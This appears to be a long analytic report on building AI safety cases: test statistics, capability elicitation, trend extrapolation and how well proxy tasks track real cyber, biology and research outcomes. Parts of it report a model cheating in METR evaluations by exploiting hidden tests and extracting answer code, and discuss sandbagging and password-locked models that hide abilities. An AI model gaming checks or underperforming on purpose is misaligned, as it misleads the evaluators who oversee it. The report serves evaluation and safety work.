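In 2013, human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes about 275 million miles without a fatality. If the analyst is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the formula gives 69 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence, it gives 476 million, and with roughly 50%, it gives the same result as the rule of three. An AI developer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million needs three million trials without a failure by the rule of three, but only about 755,000 if they are already 90% confident that the rate is a hundred times lower than that.

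The number of tests required therefore depends heavily on the prior, and if *θ* is 95% or more, the formula requires none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars the prior could come from simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by established methods. A developer might make a similar argument about a filter that blocks certain outputs. It would be much harder to justify 90% confidence in a language model itself, because nobody has a long record of similar models that passed the same checks and then proved safe. The method does not reduce the number of tests for a developer with weak prior evidence, who may need more than the rule of three requires.

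The method also can't support a claim stronger than the original goal, however long the testing lasts. A new version of the system creates further doubt. After 69 million clean miles with one version, an analyst who is 99% confident that the next version is no worse still needs about 19 million miles with that version. An analyst who is only 80% confident needs more than twice the original 69 million.

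Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that conservative bounds can lead to poor decisions later, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an old model produced 10 failures in 2,000 trials and a new one produced none in 300. The old model's measured rate is 0.5%, and the new one's upper bound is 1%. A developer comparing these numbers would keep the old model, although the evidence slightly favours the new one. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior depends on the question, so an analyst who reuses one for a different question may get an optimistic answer. Neither point rules out a conservative bound in a safety case, where the question is whether the risk is below a limit, but a developer choosing between two models should compare its best estimates for both.

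The independence problem remains, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that its results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the analyst specifies more of the prior.

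### Failure rates and capability

These methods estimate how often a model does something under given conditions, whereas an inability argument is about what the model could do with skilled users. Suppose a model makes 3,000 independent attempts to break into a practice network with one set of tools, and none succeeds. The rule of three puts its success rate with those tools below 0.1%, but gives no bound on its success rate with better ones. More attempts with the old scaffolding would not have revealed GPT-4 Turbo's jump on software exploits.

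Kaur similarly argues that a clean result is almost no evidence about what a model could do under every possible method of elicitation. This is true when even capable models rarely succeed on the test. But Kaur's formula also implies that a failed attempt is good evidence of inability if a capable model would nearly always have succeeded.

Repeating the same tasks is an inefficient way to gather evidence. If evaluators make 100 attempts at each of ten tasks and the results within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 50, so the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. The evaluators would learn more by using the same budget on more tasks and different elicitation methods.

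Evaluators also need to know how often their methods work on models that have the capability, and they can run only a limited number of tests to find out. Suppose a team tries its methods on ten independently built reference models with the capability and succeeds on all ten. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the team would miss fewer than 26% of capable models. To get that figure below 1%, it would need to test about 300 reference models without a single miss.

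## Drawing out full capability, and extrapolating from scaled-down tests

A capable model can fail a test because it refused the task, lacked a tool, ran out of time or hit a bug in the scoring. Evaluators try to rule out these explanations one at a time. If the model keeps failing, the most likely remaining explanation is that it can't do the task, at least for attackers whose methods are no better than the evaluators'.

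### Removing other explanations for failure

Refusals are often the easiest to remove, because a developer can give evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe "soft refusals", in which a model stops working on a task without saying why. A soft refusal gets the same score as a genuine inability to do the task.

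A model that isn't underperforming on purpose may still lack the right tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks on which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others on which adding a missing tool improved results by over 10%. Better tools and expert prompts remove only the obstacles that evaluators think of, so evaluators have to put in as much effort as likely attackers would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to extrapolate its elicitation resources to "those available to actors in threat models". The review scored the company 75% on this point, partly because the company didn't specify in its framework what resources it assumed those actors had.

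Evaluators can use fine-tuning when a model has a skill that none of their prompts bring out. They train the model briefly on good examples of the task, or reward it for correct answers, and test it again. Fine-tuning can also help against a model that underperforms on purpose, although it may fail if the model never produces a good answer to reward.

Finally, evaluators read the failed runs. Guidelines from METR (2024) sort failures into three types. "Spurious" failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

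METR's evaluators improve their setup on practice tasks and then run the model on a separate test set. There they correct each spurious failure or count the run as a success, but leave the real failures they couldn't fix during practice. METR also warns that a low success rate on relatively easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and that a score that drops after evaluators exclude or repeat runs suggests someone is gaming the test.

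When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. METR also acknowledged that evaluators may miss a fixable weakness that never shows up as a distinct failure, or may excuse a real failure as spurious. The second error is safer for an inability argument because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

Reading the runs can change scores a lot. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, and overly strict marking on another benchmark caused a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5.

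### Positive controls

The reference models discussed earlier serve as positive controls because evaluators already know that they have the capability. Evaluators can make such a model by deliberately hiding an ability in it, then test whether elicitation recovers that ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, one seven-billion-parameter coding model gave answers like those of a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

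On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one type of problem usually unlocked the others, even when each type had its own password.

Examples from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model became better than the weaker one but often remained far below its own true ability, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. The same difficulty will arise with any capability that exceeds what human experts can demonstrate.

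Training a model by rewarding correct answers can replace training it on examples, but only if the model sometimes answers correctly. Rewards recovered most of the hidden coding ability but much less of the mathematical ability, where the locked model was imitating a model that almost never found a solution.

A successful control therefore supports a claim only about similar conditions. Hidden abilities in an ordinary model may be harder to reach, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the task well. In a small experiment with models that learned to hide the ability from the beginning, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. The control also covers only abilities that some prompt could have brought out, so it can't show how much a model would gain from better tools.

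*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out two requirements for a good control. The ability must be hard to recover, because otherwise success shows only that the control was easy. It must also still be present, because otherwise evaluators will be looking for something the training destroyed. Password-locked models meet the second requirement but do badly on the first. Evaluators should therefore rule out an elicitation method that fails to unlock one, but treat success as only a minimum qualification.

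### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn by playing, without instructions. It doesn't test anything dangerous, but it shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI staff read some of its attempts and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. As a result, the model kept having to work out the game again. When the staff kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

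OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, later found a similar effect. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of games that it does not publish. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

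| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published the two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day. They come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters, since the adapter still gave 98.6% at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

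An evaluator with only the Standard harness could have raised the reasoning effort from low to maximum, seen the score rise from 17.5% to 62.7%, and concluded that the model was still far from mastering the games. More reasoning did not make up for the missing memory. Each elicitation step removes only one kind of obstacle, so extensive work on one step does not justify neglecting another.

The higher score is the relevant one for a safety case about misuse, because OpenAI offers these memory settings to its API customers. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. A developer who changes harnesses between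 releases can make the same mistake when measuring a trend. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Reading the runs sometimes leaves evaluators less certain. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to both the final model and a "railfree" version. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. The model put exploits in its interim submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

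METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) to more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

If a model cheats on a task, we can't tell from that run whether it could have done the task honestly. Scoring the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, and scoring it as a success may overstate it. The right score also depends on the threat. If the concern is cyberattacks, a model that breaks into a hidden test suite has demonstrated some of the relevant skill, so scoring the run as zero would be misleading.

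Even the lowest estimate gave little support for claiming a safety margin. It was below the 20 hours that METR had considered safe for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the top of its interval was twice that. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, neither of which suggested that the model was far beyond its competitors. METR had to extrapolate from other models because none of its direct measurements was robust.

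### From a smaller budget to a larger one

With more tokens, a model can explore, correct mistakes and start again. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

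AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If each further doubling added the same amount, three more, to 400 million tokens, would raise the success rate to about 46%.

Whether a model's score keeps rising with more tokens depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It counted a model's curve as flat if, at the rate of improvement seen near the limit, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On AISI's set of 71 cyber challenges, none of the ten models' curves had flattened at 50 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, all six had flattened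 by 16,000. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, but the test used only 12 problems, so solving one more was worth about eight points.

Other researchers found weaker gains. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but more slowly at large budgets. Eventually, extending a run helped less than using the same tokens for independent attempts would have. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as runs grew longer.

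Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers score long runs. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model once any of its submissions was correct, so their curves could not fall. In the study that found declines, agents had to keep working until they had used the whole budget, so they could abandon a good approach. The first method is much better suited to an attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked than to someone who has five different laboratory protocols and can't tell which is right. On a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't.

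A flat curve can also mislead. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have recorded no successes and predicted none at larger budgets. Counting how many of the attack's 32 steps each model finished gives earlier warning.

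According to AISI, forecasting high-budget performance from cheaper runs is an open question, so a developer can't yet claim credit for a budget it hasn't tested. But it can often afford to run the larger test. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and at that price five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550. The test budget should reflect what an attacker could afford during the period the safety case covers, allowing for any fall in token prices.

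### From shorter tasks to longer ones

The invented intrusion example had a threshold of 40 hours, but no practice network took longer than eight hours. The model succeeded on half of the four-hour jobs, and its estimated chance of success at 40 hours depends on which curve the evaluators extend.

Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a job. A 50% chance of success at four hours then becomes 0.5^10 at 40 hours, or about 0.1%. METR's curve falls more slowly. With the steepness implied by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons (β of about 0.8), the chance at 40 hours is about 13%. An attacker with ten independent tries at the 40-hour job would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once under the constant-risk assumption, compared with about 75% on METR's curve.

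At eight hours, the two curves give 25% and 36%. Telling them apart would take about 100 independent eight-hour tasks. Testing at 40 hours would be more efficient, where 22 failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance if the true rate were 13%. Such tasks are expensive to build, but a few may be more informative than a large collection of short ones.

AISI's set of short cyber tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. These results can't show where the model's reliability begins to fall, so any estimate for longer tasks depends almost entirely on the curve used to extrapolate. On the 20-hour network attack, the newer of the two Mythos Preview versions AISI tested succeeded six times in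 ten. That is much better evidence about long attacks, but it comes from a single network without active defenders.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors, which is a reason for reliability to fall. Irregular argues that single-task tests therefore underestimate operational risk. But difficulty with sequences would, by itself, make those tests overestimate what a model can do in a long attack.

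The token budget can also distort this extrapolation. AISI compared each task's length with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, with a lot of variation. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the model seems to reach the limit of its ability when it has only run out of tokens. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the 80% cyber time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. This sevenfold increase is larger than the factor of three that the evaluators in the intrusion example allowed for all better tools and prompts. Evaluators extrapolating to longer tasks should increase the token budget along with task length.

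### From earlier or smaller models to the final one

Developers often want to know what a model will be able to do before they finish training it, or want to rely on tests of a similar model. METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended partly on its earlier assessment of GPT-5 and on finding no critical changes in architecture, training incentives or what the model had access to.

Smaller models are cheaper to test, and letting them generate more tokens can make up for some of the difference in capability. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when used to match the larger one. But larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks, so a small model with a large token budget is likely to understate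 the final model's capability most on the tasks that matter for a safety case.

Results from an earlier version of a model can also go out of date. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this failure didn't show the model was unable to attack such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. A newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

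AISI's cyber time horizons show how a trend across models can fail to predict later ones. AISI measures these horizons at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task, and fits an exponential curve to the best models over time. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. In May, AISI reported that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

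A developer who claimed a margin of 1.5 doublings in November would have expected it to last a year. The February estimate shortens that to seven months, and results from the next two models suggest that even seven months was too long.

AISI found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out of the February estimate. No one model therefore determined the trend, but all the models came from the period the curve was fitted to. Only later models could test the forecast, and the first two that AISI reported did not match it.

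Agreement with other trends did not make the extrapolation reliable either. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* had found one of about five months on five other cyber benchmarks. The sets of tasks are separate, but they all measure the progress of the same few companies, so a release that breaks one trend may well break the others.

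The slope also depends on the token limit. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. AISI keeps the lower limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. Keeping it makes models easier to compare, but a safety case needs the growth rate at the budget attackers would use.

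Models can improve reliably on average and still get worse at some tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. So a newer model's failure on one dangerous task doesn't necessarily mean that the trend has stopped, and an older model's failure on that task is only weak evidence that the next model will fail it too.

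### When a scaled result earns credit

Extrapolation deserves credit only if evaluators have tested the relation between task size and performance near the size that matters. For the intrusion example, they could build several networks that take 20 to 40 hours to break into, record a prediction for each from the shorter tests, and then run the model on them. If they can test only up to 20 hours, the step from 20 to 40 remains an assumption, and they should use the least favourable curve that fits the data.

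They also need a record of how wrong such predictions have been. If past forecasts over the same distance missed by up to a factor of two, the developer should add at least one doubling to its allowances. A long series of forecasts would support a smaller allowance than a curve that fits old data well but has never predicted a new result. AISI's cyber trend doesn't yet have such a record, and it missed in the dangerous direction on its first clear test.

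Finally, to notice when the relation breaks, evaluators must test each new model, and later versions of the same model, on tasks hard enough to show an unexpected jump. AISI noticed that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had broken its trend, but it could not measure exactly how far, because both were close to the limit of its tasks. It is now building harder tasks, including networks with active defences. Until such tests exist, a developer whose model completes every task should keep the conservative bound.

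## Checking proxy tasks against real outcomes

Even a perfect extrapolation from eight-hour practice intrusions to 40-hour ones would show only how well the model does on practice networks. The developer also needs evidence that those results match what the model could do to a real company. Researchers can't let a model attack companies to find out, so they compare test scores with results from harmless activities that resemble the harmful one, such as beginners' laboratory work or ordinary software maintenance.

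### What makes a proxy creditable

A low score on a proxy task supports a claim of inability if:

- the proxy tests an ability that the harm requires;
- the proxy is no harder than the corresponding part of the real task;
- scores on the proxy track the real outcome across models;
- the relation between the two also holds for new models.

Evaluators can judge whether an ability is necessary for causing the harm, and how hard the proxy is, by analysing the task. A quiz in expert vocabulary, for example, may be harder than the real task for someone who could copy a video. If the ability is necessary and the proxy is no harder than the real task, any model that could cause the harm could also pass the proxy, so a model that fails every time despite good elicitation can't cause it. But most models get some of the tasks right. To work out what a score of 30% means for the real outcome, evaluators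 need data on how earlier models did on both the proxy and the real task, and a reason to expect the next model to follow the same pattern.

A correlation between proxy scores and real outcomes doesn't show that the scores match those outcomes. For example, three models might succeed on 10%, 20% and 30% of practice intrusions and on 40%, 60% and 80% of real ones. The correlation is perfect, but a developer who used the practice scores as estimates of real success rates would badly underestimate all three models.

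Correlations between AI capabilities are also easy to find, because nearly all capabilities improve as developers train larger models. Scores on a history quiz would probably rise along with hacking ability from one generation of models to the next. If a developer then trained a model specifically to hack, the quiz score would stay the same. The heart drugs in CAST broke a correlation in a similar way. Evaluators can test whether a proxy has this problem by fine-tuning a model on work close to the real task and seeing whether its proxy score rises too.

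A crude proxy that errs only by overstating a model's ability can be more useful in a safety case than a more accurate one. Suppose one test always overstates real ability by a factor of two to eight, and another is right on average but can be off by a factor of three in either direction. A developer needs no allowance for proxy error with the first test, but needs a factor of three, or about 1.6 doublings, with the second.

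### The biology trial

By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on several written tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge, although ChatGPT agent's results were mixed. If these tests were good proxies for how much a model helps beginners, beginners with access to the best models should have done much better in a real laboratory than those without.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally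 block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks, which four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did. The group with the models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and more people in the group with the models reached each step in all but one case.

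Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A safety case has to show that the data would be unlikely if the models made a dangerous difference. A significance test doesn't show this, because it only tests the hypothesis that the models made no difference. The safety case therefore depends on the upper end of the interval, which is 2.62 for the pooled estimate. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the estimate doesn't support a claim of safety, because the interval extends past the threshold. If the threshold is a tripling, the remaining margin is only 0.2 doublings, before any allowance for elicitation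 or for better models.

The trial was also too small for the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result would therefore occur 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40% after learning only that the result was not significant. The actual counts are somewhat more reassuring, since the group with the models did no better on this outcome. But the trial would have needed about 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubled success rate if the models make no difference.

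*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, warns that underpowered studies can miss real effects. It also sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, compared with the usual 0.05. The stricter level guards against false claims that AI helps people, but it would make "no significant uplift" even easier to obtain. A developer who wants to claim safety should instead state the largest uplift it could accept and show that the data rule out anything larger.

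### What the trial shows about biology tests

The trial suggests that written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models could help novices. Hong and colleagues offer some explanations. Experts write the test questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

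These explanations apply less to trained users, and Gemini 3 Pro's outside testers expected the model to help those users more. If a developer's risk model involves a skilled attacker, the developer therefore can't use the trial to discount a high test score.

A safety case also can't assume that the result holds for current models. GPT-5 became available to participants only on the 28th day of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. Later models may give fewer wrong answers, and novices have had more time to learn how to use AI models. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, although people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Participants also couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker would. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be an appropriate estimate of the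 worst case.

Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in reality. This probably raised the success rate in both groups. The trial doesn't show whether models would help more or less with the steps it left out.

A single trial also can't establish whether test scores track real uplift across models. Participants switched freely between models, so the results don't show whether a model with a higher score gave more help. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with models of different ability, and preferably predict each result from the test scores beforehand.

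### Software that passes its tests

Researchers can measure real outcomes more easily in software, because people write code every day and can readily use AI to help. In early 2025, the best models could solve roughly 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. METR then tested whether AI tools made experienced developers faster on their own projects. It recruited 16 developers, according to Fortune, and randomly chose which of their tasks they would do with AI and which without.

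The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR noted in a 2025 progress report that they believed AI was making them faster. Their mistake is a reason to distrust surveys about how much AI helps people.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up with 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

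Developers had come to depend on AI, and more of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The study therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured.

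Measurements of real outcomes can therefore also err dangerously, by understating what AI can do. A developer citing the 4% figure to show that benchmarks exaggerate would have been relying on a study that probably made this error.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects in the original trial. Its code passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without further work.

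In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that the approval rate for the AI-written patches was about 24 percentage points below their automated pass rate. About half the AI-written patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

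The automated tests overstated how often the code was ready to use, which errs on the side of caution in a safety case. METR has much less evidence about how often the tests reject good code. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found a valid patch for one problem (3.7%), but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 16%.

An attacker also doesn't need a maintainer's approval. Of the four passing submissions in METR's 2025 review, only one failed at its main function. The other three had problems such as inadequate tests or missing documentation, which wouldn't matter to an attacker who needs an exploit to work once. For an attacker's purposes, the tests would have overstated the model's ability much less than the review suggests. The model had only one attempt, without feedback, and METR says that better prompting might fix many of the problems.

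### Faster code and faster research

In one Anthropic test, a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

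Overall research progress did not speed up nearly as much. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Anthropic was judging its own model, but both findings could be true because the task covers one well-defined part of research and, as Anthropic warns, the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was.

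Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *s* set to 52, the results are:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 75% | 3.8 times |
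| 90% | 8.5 times |
| 95% | 14.6 times |

These figures are illustrative, since real research tasks don't all speed up by the same amount. They show that a large gap between a test score and the real outcome can narrow without any change in the score. If a company extended AI from 90% of the work to 95%, it could pass the tenfold speedup that METR treats as dangerous, even if the model's result on the training-code task stayed at 52. Evaluators who use this task as a proxy therefore also need to track how much of the work still depends on people.

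Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and the misjudgement by the developers in METR's study is a good reason for that caution.

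### Two attempts at open-ended research

Much of the work that remains for people is deciding which experiments are worth running and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether agents can do this work. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to computing power to answer each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

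The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented hardware and running hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear failures, which reviewers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents started with reasonable ideas, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, had similar problems.

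This is good evidence that success on engineering tasks overstates the ability to do original research, but weak evidence about how often agents would fail at it. If the two questions were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence. The very low grades are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance. But the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers, which may have affected their judgement.

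Elicitation may also have been incomplete. A software bug forced 14 restarts in one main run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because the run with fewer restarts had the same kinds of failure. They had also hoped to use a stronger model, but Anthropic had deliberately limited the abilities of Claude Fable 5 in frontier AI research.

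Before the results were known, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict them. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so most correctly expected failure. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Experts can therefore underestimate an agent's ability on one part of a project even when they are right about the whole. That mistake would matter more than the correct prediction if the dangerous activity depended mainly on engineering.

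Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that AI might speed up AI research without being able to write an original paper. In that case, failing their test wouldn't show that a model was safe, because the model could cause the harm without the ability that the test requires.

### The UK cyber range

A cyber range is a practice network where people or models can carry out a whole attack. AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", is a better proxy for an attack on a company than a set of separate challenges, because the model has to use what it finds at one step to plan the next. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%.

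This range has no active defenders, whereas a well-defended company would have staff and software looking for intruders. Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, about 19% (0.95^32) of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a 60% success rate on the range would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, it would fall to about 43%.

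In this example, the practice range greatly overstates the chance of breaking into one particular defended company. But many criminals don't care which company they break into. At a 12% success rate, someone who attacked 20 similar companies would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Some smaller organisations have nobody watching for intruders, and an attacker with a stolen password could skip some of the steps. AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, so a developer can't assume that they will fail outside practice ranges.

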